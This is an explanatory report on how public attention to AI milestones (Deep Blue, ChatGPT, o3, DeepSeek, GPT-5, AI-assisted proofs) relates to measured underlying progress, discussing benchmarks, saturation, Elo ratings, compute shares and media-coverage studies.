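# AI milestones and the progress behind them: what the public notices, what it misses, and how much faster hardware contributed

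## What is an AI milestone, and how is the progress beneath it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and most of their results drew little notice outside the field. A few events drew a great deal:

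- In May 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, a match its makers retell in IBM's *Deep Blue*.
- In February 2011 Watson, another IBM machine, beat two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*
- In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
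- In November 2022 the company OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a program that converses in ordinary language, to the public.
- In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize.
- In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

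An AI milestone is a single dated event, such as a won match, a product release or a solved problem, that the press widely reports as showing what AI can do. It usually has a yes-or-no outcome. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question of whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been open for about 90 years when it was answered yes on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT's release is an exception, since nobody won or solved anything that day.

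Such outcomes are easier to check than to interpret. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. The post congratulates Alpöge without mentioning AI. Two days later, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited Claude and added that some people wondered whether superintelligence was beginning. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, wrote that Alpöge made the discovery "working with Claude". The three accounts differ on whose achievement the proof was, which a proof checker cannot determine.

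Underlying progress is the change over time in what AI systems can do, or in what it costs to do it, whether or not anyone reports it. Unlike a milestone, it has no single date. It can be drawn as a curve, and a milestone often marks the point where the curve crosses a level people care about, such as the strength of the world champion. Deep Blue, for example, lost to Kasparov 4–2 only fifteen months before it beat him. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined such curves in fields from chess and Go to physics simulation. The data were often noisy, but improvement came mostly in small steps and was fairly smooth from year to year.

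Public attention does not track the curve of progress. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger answer to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's from September. Williams remarks that this would have been huge news if the other proof had not overshadowed it. We need a way to measure progress before we can usefully explain why attention does not track it, or say how much of the progress came from faster hardware.

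### Benchmark scores

The most common way to measure AI progress is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. One of the best known is MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

Most benchmark scores are percentages, and a plot of percentages can flatten while the system improves as fast as ever. Grace gives the example of machine translation, where progress seemed to slow when people plotted it as percentage accuracy. Yet a one-point gain at 90% arguably helps a user more than a one-point gain at 30%. Going from 90% to 91% removes one error in ten, while going from 30% to 31% removes one in seventy.

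A benchmark is saturated when systems score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. MMLU has reached this point. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90%, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score at all. A missing score is weak evidence of saturation by itself, since a developer may also skip a test because it is expensive or because the result would make its model look bad.

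In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the amount such a gap could vary through chance, which gives a ratio, R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with this chance variation and falls towards 0 when the gap is large.

If the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, their formula gives a chance variation of about 4 points. R is then about 0.5 and the index about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 80% instead, the index would drop to 0.002.

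Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks, and 29 scored 0.7 or more on their saturation index. That count depends heavily on how the index treats test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 10,000 questions is treated as though it had only 100, which makes chance variation look large. With all 10,000 counted, the chance variation in the example would be 0.4 points, and a 2-point gap would be clear. When they recalculated with full test sizes, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band on the five-band scale from "very low" to "very high". The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that half of them are saturated is much less so. The index also rises when the top models bunch together at a low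 score, where the test may be too hard for all of them.

Even so, benchmarks saturate quickly. Among those less than two years old, 43% already counted as saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance. Few benchmarks therefore cover more than a short stretch of progress, so the long-term record for language models consists of many short pieces that people had to decide how to join.

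### Elo ratings

Games have a better measure, because a game has no maximum score. However strong a program is, a stronger one can still beat it. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players gives the expected score between them. If d is the first player's rating minus the second's, then for the first player

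expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose one player has 200 points more than another. Then −d/400 is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.32, and 1/1.32 is 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. With equal ratings the formula gives 0.5, as it should.

Grace found that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Under the Elo formula, each year's best program should score about 57% against the previous year's, an edge that a spectator could easily miss in a short match.

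An Elo rating measures a player's strength only relative to the pool of opponents it was calculated from, so 2,800 on a list of chess programs and 2,800 on a list of human grandmasters need not mean the same strength. Tracking progress over a long history requires linking these pools, and those links are approximate.

Benchmarks and ratings are both biased toward problems on which progress is unusually fast, because people tend to write about those problems and developers put effort into whatever is scored. Grace concludes that progress on well-defined measures will tend to overestimate the progress people care about. For example, a program that transcribes speech very well in a quiet test room may still fail in a noisy kitchen.

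### Compute

Scores and ratings measure an AI system's output. Its main input is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it, whatever their source. IBM gives Deep Blue's speed as 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second, meaning additions, multiplications and similar operations on numbers with a decimal point. At that speed, a machine performs about 41 trillion operations in an hour. Engineers use almost the same abbreviation, "flops", for both operations per second and the total number of operations.

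A modern AI model is, roughly, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer sets those numbers. It feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model means putting a new question through the finished formula. A developer pays for training once per model and for running every time somebody uses it.

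The balance between the two varies a great deal. Deep Blue had hardly any training in this sense. Its engineers built its method for evaluating positions with advice from grandmasters, and the compute went into examining 200 million positions a second during play. The Navier–Stokes proof needed both a trained model and a lot of compute to run it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, working on the problem with a model that OpenAI had not released.

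Amounts of compute vary so widely that charts of them usually need a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. If the speed of computers doubles every two years, it grows 1,024-fold in twenty years. A logarithmic scale shows this growth as a straight line, while an ordinary scale makes it look like a sudden surge because half of the rise falls in the last two years.

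Elo ratings are logarithmic, because each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. That is why Elo has a simple relationship with compute in chess. Grace observes that when a program's speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating grows linearly, so each doubling adds about the same number of points.

### Chips, money and methods

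People often use "more computing power" to mean several different things. Hardware gains are improvements in chips that give a developer more operations per chip or per dollar. A developer can also increase compute without better hardware, by buying more chips of the same kind or running them for longer. Algorithmic progress occurs when researchers find methods that get better results from the same compute, or the same results from less.

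A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Over several years, chips improve to perform five times as many operations per dollar, a company spends twenty times as much on them, and its researchers learn to train an equally good model with a third of the compute. The company now has 5 × 20 = 100 times as much compute, and the better method makes this equivalent to 300 times the original amount.

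Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms. Log 5 divided by log 300 is 0.28, so better chips account for 28% of the gain. Spending accounts for 53% and the method for 19%. Someone who counted both chips and spending as "hardware" would therefore report 81% instead of 28% from the same facts. Many disagreements about how far hardware drove AI could come from such differences in definition.

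Real cases are harder because the three factors are not given. Grace estimates how much of the total improvement came from faster hardware and attributes the rest to software. Across the fields in the study, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which implies a hardware share of between a half and two thirds. However, this subtraction has no separate term for spending, and any error in the hardware estimate carries over into the software figure. It also assumes that the two contributions can be separated, which they can't be when a method helps only on a machine big enough to use it.

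## How closely does public attention follow single events?

Researchers usually measure public attention indirectly, by counting things such as newspaper articles and web searches, because it has no equivalent of an Elo rating. If milestones drive attention, these counts should jump after a famous event and change little between such events.

### Thirty years of one newspaper

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in total. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", though some had little to do with AI.

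Fast and Horvitz hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the paragraphs. Three workers rated each one on five-point scales for relevance to AI and optimism about AI's future. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of the newspaper's articles each year that contained at least one paragraph with an average relevance rating above 3. They used a share so that an increase in the total number of articles would not look like growing interest in AI.

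AI's share of the newspaper's coverage fell after 1987, the start of an "AI winter", when the field had failed to deliver what it promised and enthusiasm collapsed. The share reached its lowest point in 1995. Two years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, and the match is visible in the coverage. Fast and Horvitz looked for the subject keywords most strongly associated with AI articles in each period, and "chess" was among the top 50 for 1995–1999, along with "mars" and "hubble telescope". But a keyword could make the list with as few as two AI articles. The inclusion of "chess" shows that the newspaper connected it with AI in those years, but it is weak evidence of how much the match added to total AI coverage.

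The steepest rise in the series began in late 2009, with no famous contest shortly before it. Deep Blue had won twelve years earlier, Watson won more than a year later, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only in the last months the data cover. Fast and Horvitz call the cause "unclear". They note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks, a family of AI models that learn from examples. It also followed a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, part of a study of AI's long-term future that Horvitz had co-chaired.

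This is evidence against the idea that milestones drive coverage, since the largest change in thirty years started without one. It doesn't rule out an effect, because Fast and Horvitz grouped the articles by year, which is too coarse to show whether coverage increased in the weeks after Watson won its quiz show.

Fast and Horvitz also relied on a single newspaper. They compared their results with five years of Reddit posts, but only for one trend, the growing worry that people could lose control of AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed the later studies and found that many date the take-off to 2014–2016 instead. In one, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year. Another found that coverage peaked in 2018 and then declined. The New York Times was the main source for six of the largest studies,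 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Coverage and searches around ChatGPT

The increases of the 1990s and 2000s look tiny compared with later ones. For *Can we just have one day when no one mentions AI* (2025), an Irish Times columnist searched Factiva, a large database of newspapers and magazines, for headlines mentioning AI on the first Monday of August. The last column of the table converts these counts into average yearly growth.

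| Year | AI headlines that day | Growth per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9 | – |
| 2020 | 110 | ×1.7 |
| 2022 | 140 | ×1.1 |
| 2024 | 764 | ×2.3 |
| 2025 | over 2,100 | ×2.7 |

The change is far too big to be noise, even though one day a year is a small sample and two of the nine headlines from 2015 were about the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2024 counts, so one would expect its effect to show in the growth between them. But growth was at least as fast in the year to August 2025, long after the release, which a milestone theory does not predict. The 2025 count also came three days before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. The headlines that day concerned scams in Malaysia, a system learning the Luganda language in Uganda, and new billionaires in the United States and China. By then a great deal of AI news was about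 money and everyday use, which can be reported without a new milestone.

Ryazanov and colleagues gathered articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites for the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The average number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it. That is a 6.4-fold increase, although the paper's abstract gives it as tenfold.

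On most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. If those proportions held across the whole collection, roughly 210 to 420 articles a month did not mention it, still well above the earlier total of 132. So interest in AI grew beyond the product. Some of the increase could come from the method, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google Search, which may favour newer pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their collection date from before the launch.

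Coverage also took a while to arrive. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* used two databases of online and television news. More than a million people had tried ChatGPT within days, and some journalists noticed it early, but online coverage did not pick up much until January and February 2023, about two months after the launch. Near-daily television stories began at around the same time. There was much more to report by then, as Microsoft built a chatbot into Bing, Google announced a rival called Bard, and BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content.

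This complicates any comparison of attention before and after the launch. The launch probably set off these business decisions, but the sixfold rise over six months includes coverage of all of them. The launch, which readers now remember as the start, may have received less attention at the time than its consequences did.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten outlets, including TechCrunch and Wired, up to July 2024. The number of articles jumped twice, in January 2016 and in November 2022. These dates only roughly match AlphaGo and ChatGPT. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, and DeepMind didn't announce the program's earlier win over a professional until 27 January. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to add much to that month's total.

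At least the first jump could come from how outlets label their articles. The counts include only articles that the outlets filed under AI, so an outlet that opened an AI section in January would produce a jump even if it wrote no more about the subject than before.

The same analysis credits ChatGPT with a 226% rise in the prominence of natural language as a topic, meaning software that handles ordinary speech and text. But it dates the rise to between January and November 2022, when almost nobody had used ChatGPT. If the dates are right, technology reporters turned to language software before ChatGPT's release, and the general press did so afterwards.

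AI coverage also grew less at the ten outlets than on the general news sites. The ten outlets published about 155 AI articles a month on average from 2016 to November 2022 and a little over 400 afterwards, which is less than a threefold rise, compared with more than sixfold on the general news sites. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in length and method, but it makes sense that a milestone would change less for reporters who were already following the field.

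Search data could show what the public was curious about without an editor's filter, but, as *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026) explains, Google does not release its search logs. Google Trends gives only the relative popularity of terms the researcher has chosen beforehand. Ryazanov and colleagues plotted this measure for "AI" and "ChatGPT", and both rose steeply right after ChatGPT's launch.

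Rafe and Das (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Coupled-NeuralHP*. They combined American search interest in 20 terms, from "machine learning" to "deepfake", into a monthly index for 2014–2023, and modelled how the index moved with the number of AI patents published. They then tested whether this relationship changed abruptly at any of four events in 2022: the arrival of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a White House document on AI and rights, and ChatGPT.

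For each month of 2022, the study took the 24 months around it and fitted one model to the whole period, then separate models to the halves before and after. If ChatGPT had broken the pattern, splitting the data at the month of its release should have improved the fit more than splitting it elsewhere. The best split was at February 2022, when none of the four events happened, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th out of 12.

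Rafe and Das's result is a good reason to doubt claims of a clean break in 2022, but it is weak evidence about how many people went looking for AI after ChatGPT's launch. The twelve months after February 2022, a supposedly uneventful month, run into early 2023 and so include ChatGPT's first effects. The index also captures the movement that the 20 terms had in common. Rafe and Das left out of their main signal a second component, which picked up most of the surge in searches about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. On another of their measures, the size of the shift in the relationship between patents and searches, ChatGPT's launch ranked highest.

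### ChatGPT put an existing kind of model in front of the public

To tell whether attention arrived when the technology improved, we need cases where we know the dates of both the technical step and the headlines, not just a total. ChatGPT is the most famous of these cases.

OpenAI's launch post describes ChatGPT as a fine-tuned version of a model from its GPT-3.5 series. Fine-tuning means training a model further, on a smaller set of examples, after its main training. The GPT-3.5 model's main training had ended in early 2022, most of a year before the public saw the result. The trade publication AIwire (2022) reported in December that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5.

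Developers had already been using such models. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the same basic models had been available for almost a year through the company's API (application programming interface), which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own software. Ordinary people had no reason to use it. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, added that the models' raw abilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not "differ substantially".

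So a chart of benchmark scores would have shown nothing special at the end of November 2022, but the model had changed as well as the interface. OpenAI's staff had collected conversations, ranked alternative replies, and used the rankings to train the model towards the kind of reply people preferred. In the same interview, they said the conversational data had made a big difference, and Schulman called ChatGPT "more accessible and usable". A model that understands a request the first time is more useful to someone who wants help with a letter, even if it scores no higher on a multiple-choice test.

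User growth shows how much this mattered, though the usual comparison exaggerates it. Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took up to two years to reach a million users, while ChatGPT took five days. But OpenAI charged for GPT-3 and kept it behind a waiting list for much of that time, whereas ChatGPT was free and open to anyone with an email address.

According to Thompson, GPT-3 also received a lot of press coverage when it came out in 2020. But the ten technology outlets published fewer articles about AI that year than in any other year from 2016 to 2022, possibly because the pandemic crowded AI out. The release of ChatGPT, a more convenient descendant of GPT-3, later became the best-known event in the history of AI.

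### Did the press ignore o3?

On Friday 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model that used extra compute while running to work through hard problems in many steps before answering. In a TIME essay, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Lovely (2025) argued that the press had largely missed o3.

The gains were large. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months. On a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source software, o3 solved about 72%, compared with 4.4% for the best system a year earlier, although much of that improvement came from other models released during the year. François Chollet, who helped create a well-known reasoning benchmark and was known as a sceptic, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough".

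Meanwhile, Lovely writes, headlines in the New York Times, WIRED and the Wall Street Journal suggested that progress was slowing. Such stories had been appearing for several weeks, after reports that bigger models were no longer improving as much as developers had hoped.

Lovely wrote in the TIME essay that "many mainstream news sites made no mention" of o3 in the weeks after the announcement. In the accompanying newsletter post, Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely made the stronger claim that most big news sites had not mentioned it at all. Neither piece gives a count or names a site that left o3 out. The New York Times and WIRED, two of the outlets whose headlines Lovely criticises, reported on o3 the day it was announced, as did Reuters.

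"Ignored" is therefore wrong for some of the most important outlets. The weaker claim that o3 drew little coverage for the size of its gains is much more plausible. Testing it properly would require a comparison that Lovely did not attempt, for example of how many stories the same outlets ran in the first week after o3 and in the first week after ChatGPT.

Reporters had reasons to give o3 little coverage. OpenAI announced the model five days before Christmas, and in December it let only selected safety researchers test it. Journalists could report a score on a benchmark that few readers had heard of, but the public could not try the model until April 2025. Lovely notes that the gains came in graduate-level science and professional programming, where most people would never notice an improvement.

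### DeepSeek had to wait a month

Six days after the o3 announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model. The technical report put the final training run at 2.788 million hours of processor time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The $5.6 million figure, which later became famous, left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, but it was still surprisingly low for a model of that quality. V3 interested AI researchers, but few other people noticed it.

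On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on top of V3. A week later, on 27 January, the company's free chatbot app was at the top of Apple's American download chart, and shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company. Many investors had apparently concluded that if good models were this cheap to train, developers would need fewer chips.

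The cost figure behind that conclusion had been public for a month, so investors who read technical reports could have acted on it in December. Some observers were already paying attention. Eleven days before R1 was released, Lovely described DeepSeek in a newsletter post as "nipping at the heels" of the leading American models.

The market may also have reacted to R1 itself, which was a real technical step beyond V3 and brought DeepSeek close to OpenAI's reasoning models. R1 arrived together with the surge in downloads, so nobody can tell from the dates how much of the fall was due to the new model and how much to the company's sudden visibility. The evidence leans towards visibility, because R1 had been out for a week before the shares dropped and the alarming number belonged to V3. As with o3, the holidays may have contributed to the delayed reaction to V3, because few people read technical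 reports between Christmas and New Year.

DeepSeek ranked sixth worldwide in Google's list of the top trending searches of 2025, which Search Engine Journal reproduced. Google's own AI assistant, Gemini, was first. The ranking is based on growth over the previous year, which favours names that few people had searched for before. ChatGPT's absence from the global top ten therefore doesn't mean that people had stopped searching for it.

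In all three cases, the key technical step either was available to specialists before it became news or was news mainly to them. ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew wider attention once people could use the product without paying or writing code, while o3 had no product to use. These cases suggest that public access predicts attention better than benchmark scores do, though three cases that people remember because they are striking can't establish a rule.

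### What people read and what they believe

These counts don't measure what people believe, and many people evidently missed the thousands of articles. In April 2023, when coverage of ChatGPT was the most intense it had been, about half of the American voters in a Fox News poll said they were not very or not at all familiar with such programs, according to CJR.

Counting articles also doesn't show whether they are reassuring or frightening. Ryazanov and colleagues took 200 sentences from before ChatGPT's launch and 200 from after it, all mentioning AI and using the language of danger or risk. Two people independently judged AI's role in each. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch, and neutral or protective in the rest. Afterwards it was the source in about two thirds. Readers of these sites were also getting six times as many articles.

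Newspapers in different countries can present the same event differently. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The Chinese articles more often presented AlphaGo as harmless. Counting the articles would show almost equal attention in both countries but miss this difference.

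Fast and Horvitz rated the tone of articles, which gets a little closer to measuring public opinion. They found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over the thirty years, but an article's tone reflects the mood of the newspaper's writers and sources. Rafe and Das found a correlation of 0.57 between their search index and a survey question about how much people had heard about AI. They had only three surveys, and three points can easily produce a correlation of that size by chance. Having heard a lot about AI is also different from having a view about what it can do.

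Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about their expectations of AI, using 71 statements about what it might do or bring about in the next ten years. Each participant rated 15 of the statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Participants considered many of the developments likely, but also risky and of little use. Across the statements, ratings of likelihood and overall value were not significantly related. Heavy coverage could therefore raise people's expectations of AI without making them like it any better, and an article count would not show whether their opinion of it had improved.

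## Why does steady progress look like a sudden jump?

Most of the AI progress that Grace measured came in small steps, yet the events people remember seem sudden. One reason is that a yes-or-no result can flip while the ability behind it changes slowly. The timing of companies' model releases and their choice of contests also contribute. In a few cases, though, the ability itself did jump.

### Thresholds

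Suppose a chess program starts 200 Elo points below the world champion and gains 50 points a year, the average pace Grace found for chess. Eight years later it is 200 points ahead. The table shows its expected score per game under the Elo formula and its chance of winning at least four games in a six-game match, ignoring draws.

| Year | Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
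|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 24% | 3% |
| 2 | −100 | 36% | 13% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 34% |
| 6 | +100 | 64% | 63% |
| 8 | +200 | 76% | 85% |

The rating rises by the same amount in every row, but the chance of winning the match rises by about 10 percentage points in the first two years and by almost 30 in the two years after the program's rating equals its opponent's. (At equal ratings, the chance of winning is only 34% because nearly a third of matches end in a 3–3 tie.) The change is sharper in a longer match. Over 24 games, the program's chance would go from about 0.1% to over 99% in the same eight years.

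Newspapers report the result, not these percentages. Someone who hears that the machine lost in year 0 and won in year 8 could reasonably conclude that something dramatic happened in between.

The first win also doesn't reliably show when the program became the stronger player. If the program and the champion played every year, the program would have about a 60% chance of winning at least one of the first five matches, even though it would only be the champion's equal by the fifth. The less often they play, the later the first headline comes and the bigger the change looks.

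A yes-or-no test hides a system's progress until the system passes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A near miss and a hopeless attempt both count as failures on such a test, so the first model to pass may look like a sudden jump. Models can improve quickly on narrower tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

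People may also read too much into a threshold. The essay *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that early computer scientists assumed a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only chess players they knew were people. On that assumption, a win at chess looks like a leap in general intelligence, but programs came to play decent chess with methods that had little to do with it. The essay also argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Robot cars did well in an urban driving contest in 2007, but 16 years later their makers were still meeting problems that few had foreseen, such as people disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

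### Benchmark scores follow an S-curve

Benchmarks can produce the same illusion without a contest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its graph is a stretched S. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

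On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, models that start at a capability of 0.9 and improve by 0.55 units a year would score 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% in successive years. The yearly gains are 9, 40, 40 and 9 points, although the models improved by the same amount each time. Anyone who followed only this benchmark would see a breakthrough in the middle and then a plateau.

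Ho and colleagues used the formula in reverse. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take, either directly or through a chain of other tests.

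The calculation didn't use release dates or training compute, so it had no built-in trend. But when Ho and colleagues plotted the models against time, the best models of their day lay roughly on a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

How straight the line is depends partly on the assumed curve. On any one benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as being as large as one from 88% to 95%, but the data don't prove that these gains are equal. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Whatever the exact curve, a steep rise on one test is compatible with many small improvements across all of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, leading models' scores rose by 30 points within a year, according to the research institute Stanford HAI (2026). The steep part of an S-curve looks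 like this, so the rise alone isn't evidence that models improved faster than usual that year.

### The line has become steeper

Smooth progress can still speed up. Ho and colleagues found a bend in the trend in April 2024, after which the best models improved by 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. But when they tested their method on simulated data without a bend, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

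Later data strengthen the case. Epoch AI now publishes a scale of the same kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained only 6 points a year.

The tests might explain some of the bend. Many of the benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the things reasoning models do best. If the newer tests also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, a change in the tests could appear in the formula's results as a change in the models.

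Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed one. The evidence for a speed-up is good in mathematics and programming and much more limited elsewhere.

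Progress at one company, Anthropic, may have sped up again since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

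### Release dates and the disappointment over GPT-5

The public sees an AI model only when a company releases it, so even steady progress looks like a series of jumps. If scores rise 14 points a year, a new record once a year is a jump of 14 points, while a new record every seven weeks is a jump of about 2. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks.

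Steps of 2 points are hard for even specialists to see, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart had the same model at 166.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, is the best-known case of a large advance that felt small. These are the scores from Ho and colleagues, using the highest reasoning setting for o3 and GPT-5:

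| Model | Release | Capability | Distance to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | 0.56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | – |

Many people had expected much more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted the model as a PhD-level expert in any subject. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and within days The New Yorker published an article about what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

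GPT-5 was about as big an advance over GPT-4 as its name implied. Epoch AI compared the models using METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so the horizon doubled about every six months in both periods.

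But reviewers compared GPT-5 with o3, the best model they already had, which had been out for less than four months. At the trend of 0.55 units a year, the expected gain over that time was about 0.17, and the actual gain was 0.14. On the trend line that Epoch AI fitted a year later, the value for GPT-5's release date was 150.07, and GPT-5 scored 150.00. GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend, and people who had followed every model since GPT-4 had already seen most of the improvement.

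This explains the specialists' disappointment better than ordinary users'. A few days after the launch, Altman wrote that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the standard paid plan had been using reasoning models on a given day. For nearly everyone else the previous model was GPT-4o, so they should have noticed a big improvement. Many complained anyway, for reasons that capability scores don't measure. People missed the warmer manner of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn and soon brought back for paying customers. The software that decided when GPT-5 should reason at length had also failed on launch day, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber".

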